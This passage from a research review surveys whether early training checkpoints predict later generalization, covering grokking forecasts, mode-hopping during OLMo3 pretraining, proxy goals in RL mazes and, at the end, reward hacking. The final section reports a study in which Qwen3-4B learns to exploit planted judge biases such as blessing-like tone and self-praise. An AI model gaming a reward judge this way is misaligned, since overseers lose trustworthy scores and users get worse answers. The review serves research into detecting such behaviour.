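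A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that flat probe accuracy can hide a difference. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the model further on moral stories, on plain statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary text. Peak probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three. The copy trained on plain statements was more fragile. It tolerated an average noise level of 5.63, compared with 6.94 and 7.38 for the other two.

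Neither accuracy nor fragility measures reliance. For that, researchers need an intervention, such as deleting the key frequencies to calculate excluded loss.

### Forecasting a change before it begins

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They compared how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. Heat maps of the two quantities looked similar, and the researchers concluded that early oscillations can indicate later grokking.

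If the method worked reliably, it could predict grokking after 4% of the run. But the evidence is a resemblance between heat maps, which doesn't give an error rate. Both plotted quantities also depend on the learning rate and weight decay, which the developer sets beforehand, so a useful forecast would have to be more accurate than one based on those settings alone. Nanda and colleagues found that many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, a related kind of instability, so a smooth loss curve doesn't settle whether a network will grok. The method also predicts only whether a network will generalize, not what it will learn.

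Later attempts use the geometry of the loss. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) builds on Xu's finding that the parameters of a grokking network move mostly along one line. Curvature perpendicular to that line increases 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalizes. The warning time is proportional to the time to grok raised to the power 1.27, so a run that takes twice as long to grok gives about 2.4 times as much warning. Such a signal would be useful for detecting a change that is under way, but warning time can be measured only in runs that generalize, so this relationship gives no false-alarm rate. *ILDR* (2026) also proposes a geometric method for detecting grokking early.

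*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tests the hypothesis that the time until a transition depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Even if the hypothesis is right, a developer could not use it to predict timing from an early checkpoint alone, because the checkpoint supplies only the starting free energy and the network has not yet found the next solution.

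Forecasts are more successful when researchers fully understand the task. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that in some simple models, including linear ones, the time to grok can be predicted from the amount of data, the strength of regularization and the geometry of the problem. These predictions don't require a checkpoint.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, comes closest to predicting the order in which solutions appear. Transformers learned to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. They first relied on the few tokens just before it, a shortcut similar to matching a verb to the nearest noun. Later they learned the hidden structure of the sentence, one level at a time. The loss paused at a series of plateaus, and Parley could calculate the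 loss at each one from the statistics of the grammar. A checkpoint on the first plateau would reveal only the shortcut, but the calculation also covers the later stages. It doesn't predict when they occur, because Parley leaves open how much data each stage requires. It also requires a complete description of how the training data are generated, which developers have for an artificial grammar but not for ordinary text.

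## Do language models keep the way of generalizing they show midway through pretraining?

In the artificial grammar that Parley studied, transformers moved from relying on a shortcut to relying on the structure of the sentence in a predictable order. Large language models seem less orderly. They can drop a shallow rule, return to it and drop it again during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next token of ordinary text.

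### Swings in OLMo3 and Apertus

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). The developers of both models publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints, hundreds for OLMo3 and more than 40 for Apertus. The models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as the standard rule for efficient training recommends, so they were not undertrained. The text was in random order, and the team left out later training stages that use different data.

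In each test, a shallow pattern and the real task lead to different answers, so the questions are distinguishing inputs. In one test, the prompt contains 32 correctly solved arithmetic problems whose answers run from 1 to 32 in order, starting with 8 − 7 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. The next problem is 68 − 62. A model that continues the sequence answers 33, and one that does the arithmetic answers 6. Wen and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives the two answers, so it can't fail merely by formatting its answer badly.

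| What comes first in the prompt | Test question | Answer from the shallow pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with their labels reversed | Label "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Sums whose answers run from 1 to 32 | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Claims that are obviously true or false | Does silver conduct electricity better than copper? | False | True |
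| Nothing | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| 90 unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler | Who is your doctor? | No fixed wrong answer | Theo Morell |

OLMo3 32B scored 81% on the sums after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. With 494 questions, sampling error is only about two points either way. If we count each question toward whichever of the two answers is more probable, the reliance score pₜ − gₜ went from −0.62 to +1 and back to −0.63 while the model trained on less than 2% more text.

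Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they found it in both model families and across their tests. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo3 32B identified Hitler from the 90 facts in about 90% of attempts, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. This accuracy was measured on only five questions, each asked 200 times. The swings also affected what checkpoints learned from further training. The same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more prone to misaligned answers and others slightly less prone.

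### Is it only noise?

The swings don't seem to come from noisy evaluations. Noise should make scores on other tests jump too, but they stayed steady on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, word problems and general knowledge. Wen and colleagues also averaged their results over four random choices of prompt examples. The swings remained when the team plotted the difference between the two answers' probabilities, so they don't seem to come from right-or-wrong scoring exaggerating small changes either.

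Oscillation in the optimizer was a more serious candidate, because a large learning rate can make the parameters bounce across a valley in the loss. The team tested this by training a checkpoint for one more step on randomly chosen documents, using several batch sizes and learning rates, and its answers hardly changed. They also averaged the parameters of five consecutive checkpoints, which should cancel out any bouncing, but this only made the swings milder. The single-step test rules out flips from one update to the next. Slower drift over the many updates between two published checkpoints is still possible, and the researchers' own explanation is of this kind.

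The researchers suggest that circuits for the real task compete for limited capacity with shallow circuits learned early on, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which ones win. To test the text's role, they continued training an OLMo3 32B checkpoint on three selections from the pretraining data. With random text, its score on the sums kept swinging. Text that had pushed the original run towards the number sequence kept the model following the sequence, and text that had pushed it towards arithmetic kept it doing arithmetic. This is good evidence that the text matters, though it covers only one test, and they call the experiment preliminary.

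The evidence about circuits is weaker. In an initial blog post in May 2026, Wen and colleagues described the modes as distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits. They dropped that wording from the later paper and did not examine the circuits directly in either version. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

The linear model of a shortcut and a core feature suggests how such swings could coexist with steady benchmark scores. Suppose the shallow pattern contributes 1.0 to the output and the real task contributes 1.1. On ordinary questions the contributions add up to 2.1, and on distinguishing inputs they oppose each other, leaving a margin of 0.1 for the task. If training on the next stretch of text happens to swap the two values, the total is still 2.1, but the answer to every distinguishing input flips. All 494 sums contain the same sequence that favors the shallow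 pattern, so their answers could flip almost together. The collapse from 81% to 0% might then reflect a small change in the model. The probability plots can't confirm or rule this out, because probabilities also change quickly when two answers are closely matched.

### Model size and the choice of test

The smaller models were often easier to predict because they kept failing. OLMo3 7B scored close to 0% on a letter-counting test throughout pretraining and mostly gave the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball question, so a forecast from almost any checkpoint would have been right. OLMo3 32B solved such problems more often but could suddenly lose the ability. When Wen and colleagues plotted the results against computation instead of the amount of text, the larger models had no advantage.

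A checkpoint that follows the real task on one test may follow the shallow pattern on another. The team compared scores on two collections of film reviews with reversed labels, SST-2 and IMDB, and found a correlation of 0.43 across checkpoints. The correlation was below 0.1 between sentiment and topic classification, but strong between paraphrased versions of the same dataset. The researchers suspect that differences in the shallow cues explain the weaker correlations, since IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 reviews and contain more words such as "happy" or "sad". Correlations were higher in the larger models, but even there a developer could not safely draw conclusions about other proxies from testing one.

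The model's internals were not much help in identifying good checkpoints. Wen and colleagues tried seven measures based on activations or gradients, most of which estimate how complex the model's solution is. For each measure, they picked the layer where it correlated best with performance on the tests. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, compared with 0.4 for a random measure given the same choice of layer. Good checkpoints could have high or low complexity, even at the same layer, so a preference for simple solutions doesn't explain which ones did well.

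The differences between checkpoints can outlast pretraining. The team chose two OLMo3 32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on most tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same further training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust to attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer (53% against 21%). It even did better than the final checkpoint. Typical differences are probably smaller, because the team picked these two as extremes.

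### An ability that fades while the loss improves

The reversed-label test depends on in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing the parameters. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that small transformers can acquire this ability and then lose it, even as the training loss keeps falling.

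The researchers gave the network eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label of a matching character in the prompt or memorize the labels of all 1,600 classes. To tell which it was doing, they relabelled the characters in test prompts as 0 or 1 at random, which made memorized labels useless.

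Accuracy on these prompts rose and later fell, while memorization slowly improved. Earlier researchers used the same setting but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, and saw no sign that it would fade. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. They describe the result as the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

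Deeper networks also lost the ability to learn in context. The decline was slower in wider networks and in networks trained on more classes. A skewed training set, in which a few classes are common and many are rare, delayed it. Words in natural language have a similar distribution, and the researchers suggest this may be why nobody had reported such a loss in large language models. With a moderate penalty on large weights, in-context learning lasted until the end of the runs. This fits Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument, since copying a label from the prompt seems to need smaller weights than memorizing every class.

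Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer version of the network. It ended up with a hybrid strategy that uses memorized labels but chooses only among the labels in the prompt. The researchers tested which strategy dominated by swapping the two labels in a prompt, because in-context learning gives the swapped label and the hybrid gives the memorized one. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, while the answers shifted from mostly swapped to mostly memorized.

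Attention heads (the parts of a transformer that fetch information from other tokens) in the second layer copied a label from the prompt under both strategies. The change happened in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to the current one. When the researchers gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, their behaviour barely changed, except in checkpoints from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the strategy stopped changing.

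The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appeared. On data that required in-context learning, the network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer of a fully trained network that used the hybrid strategy. Once a network had fully learned the hybrid strategy, however, in-context learning never emerged, even on data that would otherwise have produced it.

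The paper condenses this mix of competition and cooperation into a small mathematical model. In simplified form, its loss is

(L₁ + μ)L₂ + αC

where L₁ is the error of the fast strategy (in-context learning), L₂ is the error of the slow one (the hybrid), and C is a cost for having both, weighted by α. The full model also lets the two strategies share components. The constant μ gives the fast strategy a permanent disadvantage. Once the fast strategy is perfect, L₁ is zero and the first term is μL₂. If μ is above zero, the network can still gain by improving the slow strategy, and the cost of having both then drives out the fast one. If μ is zero, there is nothing left to gain and the fast strategy stays.

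Singh and colleagues used the model to look for data that would make in-context learning last. They guessed that its disadvantage came from having to match two different drawings of the same character. When they put the exact drawing to be labelled into the prompt, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. An early strategy may therefore last or fade depending on whether a slower one would eventually reach a lower loss, and a checkpoint that already performs well on its training data may contain little evidence of that.

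### Grammar that arrives late

Small transformers can also start to generalize better long after they appear to have finished learning. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained networks to turn statements into questions. A word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, works for "The dog can bark" but turns "The dog that can bark has slept" into "Can the dog that bark has slept?" The correct rule is hierarchical and moves the main clause's auxiliary, "has". Both rules fitted the training set perfectly, and the researchers tested the networks on held-out sentences for which the rules give different questions.

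They trained ten networks at each of five depths for 300,000 steps. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences levelled off early, which is where earlier researchers had stopped training. At that point, networks of the best depth averaged under 40% accuracy on the distinguishing sentences. By the end of training, their average had risen to somewhat under 90%. On a second task, changing the tense of verbs, it rose from under 50% to somewhat under 80%.

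In the linear model, a shortcut lasts forever if no training example conflicts with it. Here, nothing in the training set favoured the hierarchical rule, but most networks of intermediate depth still learned it, so something other than training error must have favoured it. Weight decay is one candidate, as in grokking.

The change did not happen in every run. Very shallow and very deep networks rarely learned the hierarchical rule, and even at a suitable depth, networks learned it with only some random seeds. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) attributes unstable hierarchical generalization to the training data. Wen and colleagues also look for the cause of the swings in OLMo3 in its training data.

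Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would distinguish the networks that generalize. They measured how closely each network's computation resembled a tree, the usual way of representing grammatical structure. Networks of the depth that generalized best scored highest, while weight size and attention concentration did not distinguish them. But the tree that best matched a network's computation came to resemble the correct grammar in every network, including those that never generalized, so here too a network could represent the grammar without relying on it.

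### What stays stable

The benchmark scores, however, were steady, and Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuits in language models can also stay functionally stable over much of pretraining. A model's behaviour can still change even if a circuit is stable. In the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues, the second layer kept copying labels while the network's overall strategy changed. OLMo3 might likewise keep its arithmetic circuit at a checkpoint where another circuit produces the answer.

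OLMo3 7B itself also shows some evidence of stability, though the source is an exploratory post that a forum's automatic filter rejected. Maruyama and Pace tracked the directions in the network's activations that separate seven kinds of harmful request from harmless ones, over 39 checkpoints. Each kind's relation to general harmfulness settled within about the first 1,000 steps and changed little afterwards. But some relations among the seven kinds were already visible before training began, so part of this stability may come from the wording of the requests.

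Other internal properties appear late in training. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make checkpoints of the Crystal language model respond angrily by adding a direction for anger to their activations. This had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it became sharply more effective. Before then, the model could already express anger when prompted to. A developer who tried the method halfway through training would have had no reason to expect it to work on the finished model.

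### How many checkpoints are enough?

If a model follows the shallow pattern at 20% of its checkpoints, scattered at random, a developer who tests one checkpoint has an 80% chance of missing the pattern. That chance falls to 33% with five checkpoints, 11% with ten, and about 1% with twenty. If the model follows the pattern at only 5% of its checkpoints, a developer who tests twenty still has a 36% chance of missing it.

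The spacing between checkpoints matters too. OLMo3's collapse at 2.19 trillion tokens was over by the next checkpoint that Wen and colleagues report, 20 billion tokens later. Many studies sample far less densely. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) uses six checkpoints per model, and those for OLMo-2 7B are about 420 billion to 1.35 trillion tokens apart. The paper reports that OLMo-1B does over 2% worse after instruction tuning when it is pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Six checkpoints may be enough to reveal a long-term trend like this, but they could easily miss a short collapse.

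Other studies choose checkpoints to find when a skill first appears. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracks how OLMo-2 models compare things such as the areas of countries. In its controlled experiments, models go through a phase of relying on how often names appear in text. For OLMo-2, it uses 26 checkpoints per model, one every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000 and then at growing intervals. This spacing suits the study of early phases, but it leaves the widest gaps late in pretraining, where Wen and colleagues found OLMo3 still switching between ways of generalizing.

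When a model swings in and out of the shallow pattern, the share of recent checkpoints that follow the pattern is a better forecast than the latest checkpoint alone, unless the swings last long enough for neighbouring checkpoints to agree. If 20% of recent checkpoints follow the pattern, the final one has roughly a one-in-five chance of following it, so the developer still has to test the final checkpoint. The developer also needs a dense series of checkpoints to know that behaviour has been steady, even though a single checkpoint would give the same forecast in that case.

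## How do the goals of reinforcement learning agents change during training?

Nobody has counted how often OLMo3's pretraining text conflicts with the shallow patterns that the model keeps returning to. In a small game, by contrast, researchers can set how often following a proxy makes the agent miss its reward, and check the agent's behaviour in every possible situation.

### The mouse and the corner

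Elliott and colleagues used a simplified version of the corner maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed. The mouse moves on an open 11-by-11 grid, and an episode ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. The mouse and the cheese can occupy only 14,520 combinations of positions, so the researchers could calculate a policy's average reward exactly.

The experiments varied two settings. One was the mixing parameter α, the share of episodes in which the cheese appears in a random cell. In all other episodes it sits in the top-left corner, so if α is 0.6, the cheese is there about 40% of the time.

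The discount rate γ determines how much the mouse loses by being slow, since reaching the cheese on step T earns γ^(T−1). With γ at 0.98, a ten-step route earns 0.83 and a 14-step route earns 0.77. With γ at 0.99, the same routes earn 0.91 and 0.88, so the mouse loses less by wandering.

Regret is the gap between the best attainable average return and the policy's own:

G = R_max − R

It plays the part that loss plays in a classifier, and an optimal policy has a regret of zero.

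### From the corner to the cheese

The untrained mouse moved at random. Training then typically went through three phases, with long plateaus separated by fairly quick changes. The complexity figures are average LLC estimates from 25 runs with α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98.

| Phase | What the mouse does | LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 (6) |
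| Corner | Takes a shortest route to the corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 (47) |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 (85) |

The drift phase resembles the constant-answer phase in image classifiers, because the mouse behaves the same way in every state. It still ends up in the corner, so a test with moved cheese could easily record it as pursuing the corner. Only a test like CoinRun's permeable wall would distinguish drifting into the corner from pursuing it.

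In the corner phase, the mouse uses the cheese's position only to choose among equally short routes to the corner. Counting positions shows that a randomly placed cheese lies on one of these routes in 29% of cases, and the mouse misses it in the other 71%. With α at 0.6, the mouse therefore earns nothing in about 42% of episodes. Yet in the run that Elliott and colleagues present in detail, the mouse was still in this phase after 2,000 updates, so stopping training then would have produced a mouse that went to the corner.

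The researchers detected all three phases in 23 of the 25 runs. That share is probably higher than usual, because they chose these values of α and γ to maximize the number of runs with two transitions. They report that complexity declined gradually within the cheese phase in every run, which suggests that no run ended in the corner phase. If so, a forecast that the mouse would keep its corner-phase goal would have been wrong in every run.

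### Opposing staircases

During training, regret falls in steps while the LLC rises in steps, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call opposing staircases. They had predicted it by extending the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret and training examples with episodes.

Unlike the network in the grokking experiment, the mouse gets new data at every update, so n grows during training. How the theory relates to gradient descent is also an open question here.

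A rough calculation suggests that the formula does not predict when the mouse will switch. The corner and cheese phases differ by about 200 in LLC and, with α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, by roughly 0.37 in regret, which would put the critical number of episodes between 4,000 and 5,000. The mouse had probably seen many more than that after 2,000 updates, since each update uses a batch of episodes. The researchers claim only the qualitative prediction that complexity will rise as regret falls, and their results support it.

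The LLC also shows steps that don't appear in the overall size of the weights, which grew steadily from about 70 to 77.

Another of their measurements could help a developer who has no distinguishing inputs. They estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where a mouse in the corner phase and one in the cheese phase both score perfectly. The switch between these phases still often appeared as a spike or a sudden change in the slope of the LLC, but these estimates were much noisier than the usual ones.

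### How often must the corner be wrong?

The corner remains the final goal if α is zero or if training stops too early. If α is 1, the mouse has no reason to favour the corner and skips the phases in which it does. Elliott and colleagues compared four values of α between 0.4 and 0.7 and three values of γ between 0.97 and 0.99, with 14 or 15 runs for each combination. The drift phase began early in all of them. A simple formula predicts how many updates the mouse then needs to reach the corner phase:

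updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

The formula is never off by more than 9.1%. It gives about 990 updates when α is 0.6 and γ is 0.98, and about 740 when γ is 0.97. A developer could make this forecast from the settings without a checkpoint, but only after fitting the formula to other runs. Puzzlingly, a higher α delays the change in the formula, although the researchers argue that it gives the mouse more reason to leave the drift phase.

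With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse went directly from drifting to seeking the cheese, with no corner phase. With γ at 0.98 and α at 0.7, only some runs skipped the corner phase. A small difference in how much the designers penalize slowness can therefore determine whether any checkpoint shows the corner proxy.

These comparisons do not cover values of α between zero and 0.4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used mazes with interior walls and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

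| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The mouse kept the proxy despite having seen it fail during training. Training in the corner maze lasted 200 million steps, and each episode lasted at most 128 steps, so the mouse played at least 1.5 million episodes. With α at 1%, the cheese was placed at random in more than 15,000 of them, yet the mouse still headed for the corner at the end of training.

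The low threshold in the dish maze is surprising, because the researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the input to make it especially easy to detect, which by itself should have made that proxy harder to dislodge. One possible reason is that touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish can no longer get the cheese. In the corner maze, it can visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese. With γ at 0.999, a 50-step detour reduces the discounted reward by only about 5%. The experiments don't test this explanation. Training for much longer made the mouse only slightly more robust in the dish maze.

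An agent may also start pursuing the intended goal in some situations before others. For each training setup in the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one mouse in 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Mice trained with more distinguishing levels generally reached the cheese in more places, though some still missed it in certain places. A developer who tested just one new cheese location could therefore get a misleading result.

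Whether the proxy takes over depends on how often the agent trains on distinguishing levels, which can differ from how often the level generator makes them. By repeating and editing such levels, the researchers' strongest adversary kept the proxy from taking over in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that they tried. This adversary can calculate the best attainable return for each level, an advantage that real developers would usually lack.

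### Preferences left over from an earlier goal

Brown and Young changed the rewarded object partway through training, whereas the corner-maze experiments keep the reward the same throughout. They first trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach one coloured shape, such as a red cross. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on one of eight red or black shapes. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They tested all 108 agents, the 12 originals and their 96 copies, on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

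The researchers first checked whether the agents had consistent preferences. For each agent, they used three quarters of the object pairs to give every object a score, similar to a chess rating. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents had therefore learned fairly coherent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between most of these objects during training.

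Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and blocked new preferences. For example, an agent trained on another red shape before the red cross valued red highly, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

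The training curves suggest why. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some runs the agent already pursued one of the new goal's features, so reward did not drop. An agent that goes to anything red already earns most of the reward for reaching a red cross, so it has little to gain from learning the shape. This resembles gradient starvation. The order of the two goals also made a clear difference only when they shared a feature.

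### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young tried to predict these preferences from the sequence of training goals, without examining the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network of 4.8 million parameters with a learner that has only ten adjustable numbers. These determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its two features. If the maze contains only that object, the learner reaches it with probability

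eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ)

Training on an object raises its value, v, until it reaches 1/τ, where τ is a constant that allows for imperfect pursuit of the goal. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final v of 1.43 and a probability of 81%.

Suppose the new goal already has value v₀ when a stage begins. If the stage runs until learning stops, it changes the feature values by

Δu = (1/τ − v₀) · Mφ/(φᵀMφ)

Here φ is a list with a 1 for each of the goal's two features and a 0 for every other feature. The matrix M describes how readily the agents learn each feature and how training on one feature affects the values of the others. The factor (1/τ − v₀) produces the blocking. If earlier training has made the new goal attractive, this factor is small and the values hardly change.

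The table applies the formula with the fitted τ and M, starting from zero for simplicity.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the value of diamonds persists through a stage in which no diamond appears, while the value of red rises and that of the cross falls. Reversing the order more than doubles the value of the cross, even though the agent has trained on the same two objects.

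Brown and Young fitted the method to 298 agents, including 190 trained in additional setups, some with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. When they ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object, accuracy was 79.0%. They measured both figures on the same agents they had used to fit the method.

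For agents left out of the fit, the method's predictions had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.153, compared with 0.151 when it was fitted to all the agents and 0.368 for guessing that every outcome was equally likely. This divergence measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones and is zero for a perfect prediction. The method still did well on agents with two stages of training when it was fitted only to agents with one (0.185, against 0.378 for guessing).

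Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 77.3% when the method used only the last goal, so the earlier goal helps predict the final preferences. Accuracy fell only to 87.1% when the method used both goals but ignored their order. Order has a real effect, but it accounts for little of the overall variation.

The experiment used one type of network and trained each agent only once. The reward also changed between stages, which limits what the results can show about checkpoints. When the reward stays constant, the proxy that was useful at the checkpoint usually keeps earning reward, so it may be even more likely to persist.

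### Early experience within a single run

Early learning can also have lasting effects when the reward stays the same. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias in deep reinforcement learning: agents tend to rely too heavily on their first experiences and learn too little from later ones. Agents performed better when the researchers periodically reset part of the network but kept the stored experience. The study measured reward, so it shows that early training can limit later learning but doesn't establish whether early goals last.

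AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, supplemented an early cue with others later in training. McGrath and colleagues examined its checkpoints in 2022 to see which human chess concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, was a good predictor early in training. Subtler concepts such as mobility and king safety became important later.

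Material is a proxy for winning, and a successful sacrifice is an input that distinguishes the two. But material is also a useful part of a good evaluation, so training could improve the network by adding to it rather than discarding it. An early checkpoint would have identified a proxy that the finished network still used, but not the exceptions it had learned. Elliott and colleagues warn against assuming that training always refines early policies in this way, since their mouse adopted a qualitatively different one.

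### When reward removes a proxy

Most of these findings are compatible once we consider how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy. When α is zero, the mouse loses nothing by going to the corner, and the habit stays. When α is 0.01, the mouse loses at most 1% of the attainable return, and ordinary training leaves the habit in place. When α is 0.6, the mouse loses its reward in about 42% of episodes and eventually drops the habit. In the second stage of the experiment with the blue diamond and the red cross, no blue diamond appears, so the agent loses nothing by keeping its old preference.

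Latent policy gradients show how this works when an unrewarded object is also in the maze. Let P_g be the probability that the learner goes to the goal and P_d the probability that it goes to the other object. Each update changes the feature values in proportion to

(1 − P_g)Mφ_g − P_d Mφ_d

where φ_g and φ_d list the features of the two objects. The second term lowers the value of the unrewarded object, but only as far as the learner still chooses it. If that object never appears, P_d is zero and the old preference remains. As the preference weakens, P_d shrinks and so does the pressure to weaken it further. Some of the preference can therefore remain even after the agent has almost stopped acting on it in training.

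The reward lost by pursuing the proxy doesn't fully explain which goal an agent adopts, since the threshold in the dish maze was about a tenth of the threshold in the corner maze. In the corner maze, the final goal is hardest to forecast when distinguishing levels make up between 1% and 10% of the total, because their share alone isn't enough to predict it. An early checkpoint might be most useful in this range. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly report behaviour at the end of training, and the systematic comparison by Elliott and colleagues starts at 40%.

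## Can reward hacking and misalignment be foreseen from a language model's early checkpoints?

In CoinRun and the corner maze, only the intended goal earned reward, so an agent that followed a proxy could at best earn as much as one that pursued the goal. Training a language model often presents a harder case, in which the proxy earns more. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning with another model scoring the answers, and that model may, for example, score long answers above good ones. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task better. A developer would like to know from an early checkpoint whether a model will do this and which flaw it will exploit.

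### Which bias the model exploits, and when

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a judge so that they could watch a model find them. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and added a bonus to the judge's score:

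reward = clean score + 0.5b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The feature was a particular choice of words, a particular layout, a tone of blessing or reassurance, or praise for the answer itself. There were eight runs, one for each combination of these four features and two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

To find the onset of hacking, Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means a fifth of the answers earned it. They averaged both measures over five steps and took the first step at which both had reached their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share, and used the most common result. The table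 also shows the range across the 12 pairs.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health questions | Wording | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Wording | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
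| Instructions | Layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Without a planted bias, the benchmark scores were 47.4 for health and 33.3 for instructions. The two remaining runs, one with a tone bias on instructions and the other with a layout bias on health questions, never began to hack.

A check at step 60 would have found no hacking in any run. A check at step 100 would have caught the tone and wording biases on health questions and missed the other four. Self-praise came last in both tasks and also left the model with the lowest benchmark scores. Each run had only one bias, and the researchers leave combinations to later work. A real judge probably has several biases, and if a model learned to exploit them in this order, an early checkpoint would show some odd habits of tone and wording but not the self-praise that would appear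 later.

Wang and colleagues did find a clue in the early answers, an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. Within each task, the lower the ratio, the later the onset. If the ratio were irrelevant, there would be a 1 in 36 chance of a perfect order in both tasks. The researchers suggest that training reinforces a feature along with successful answers if the two tend to occur together. But a developer can calculate this ratio only for a feature that someone already suspects. The published ratios also cover only the six runs that hacked, so readers can't tell whether the ratio would have distinguished them from the two that didn't.

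How fast hacking spreads after onset may be predictable from the untrained model, without a checkpoint. Use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the layout bias. The layout was also the feature the untrained model produced least reliably when the researchers asked for it, 66% of the time compared with at least 95% for the others.

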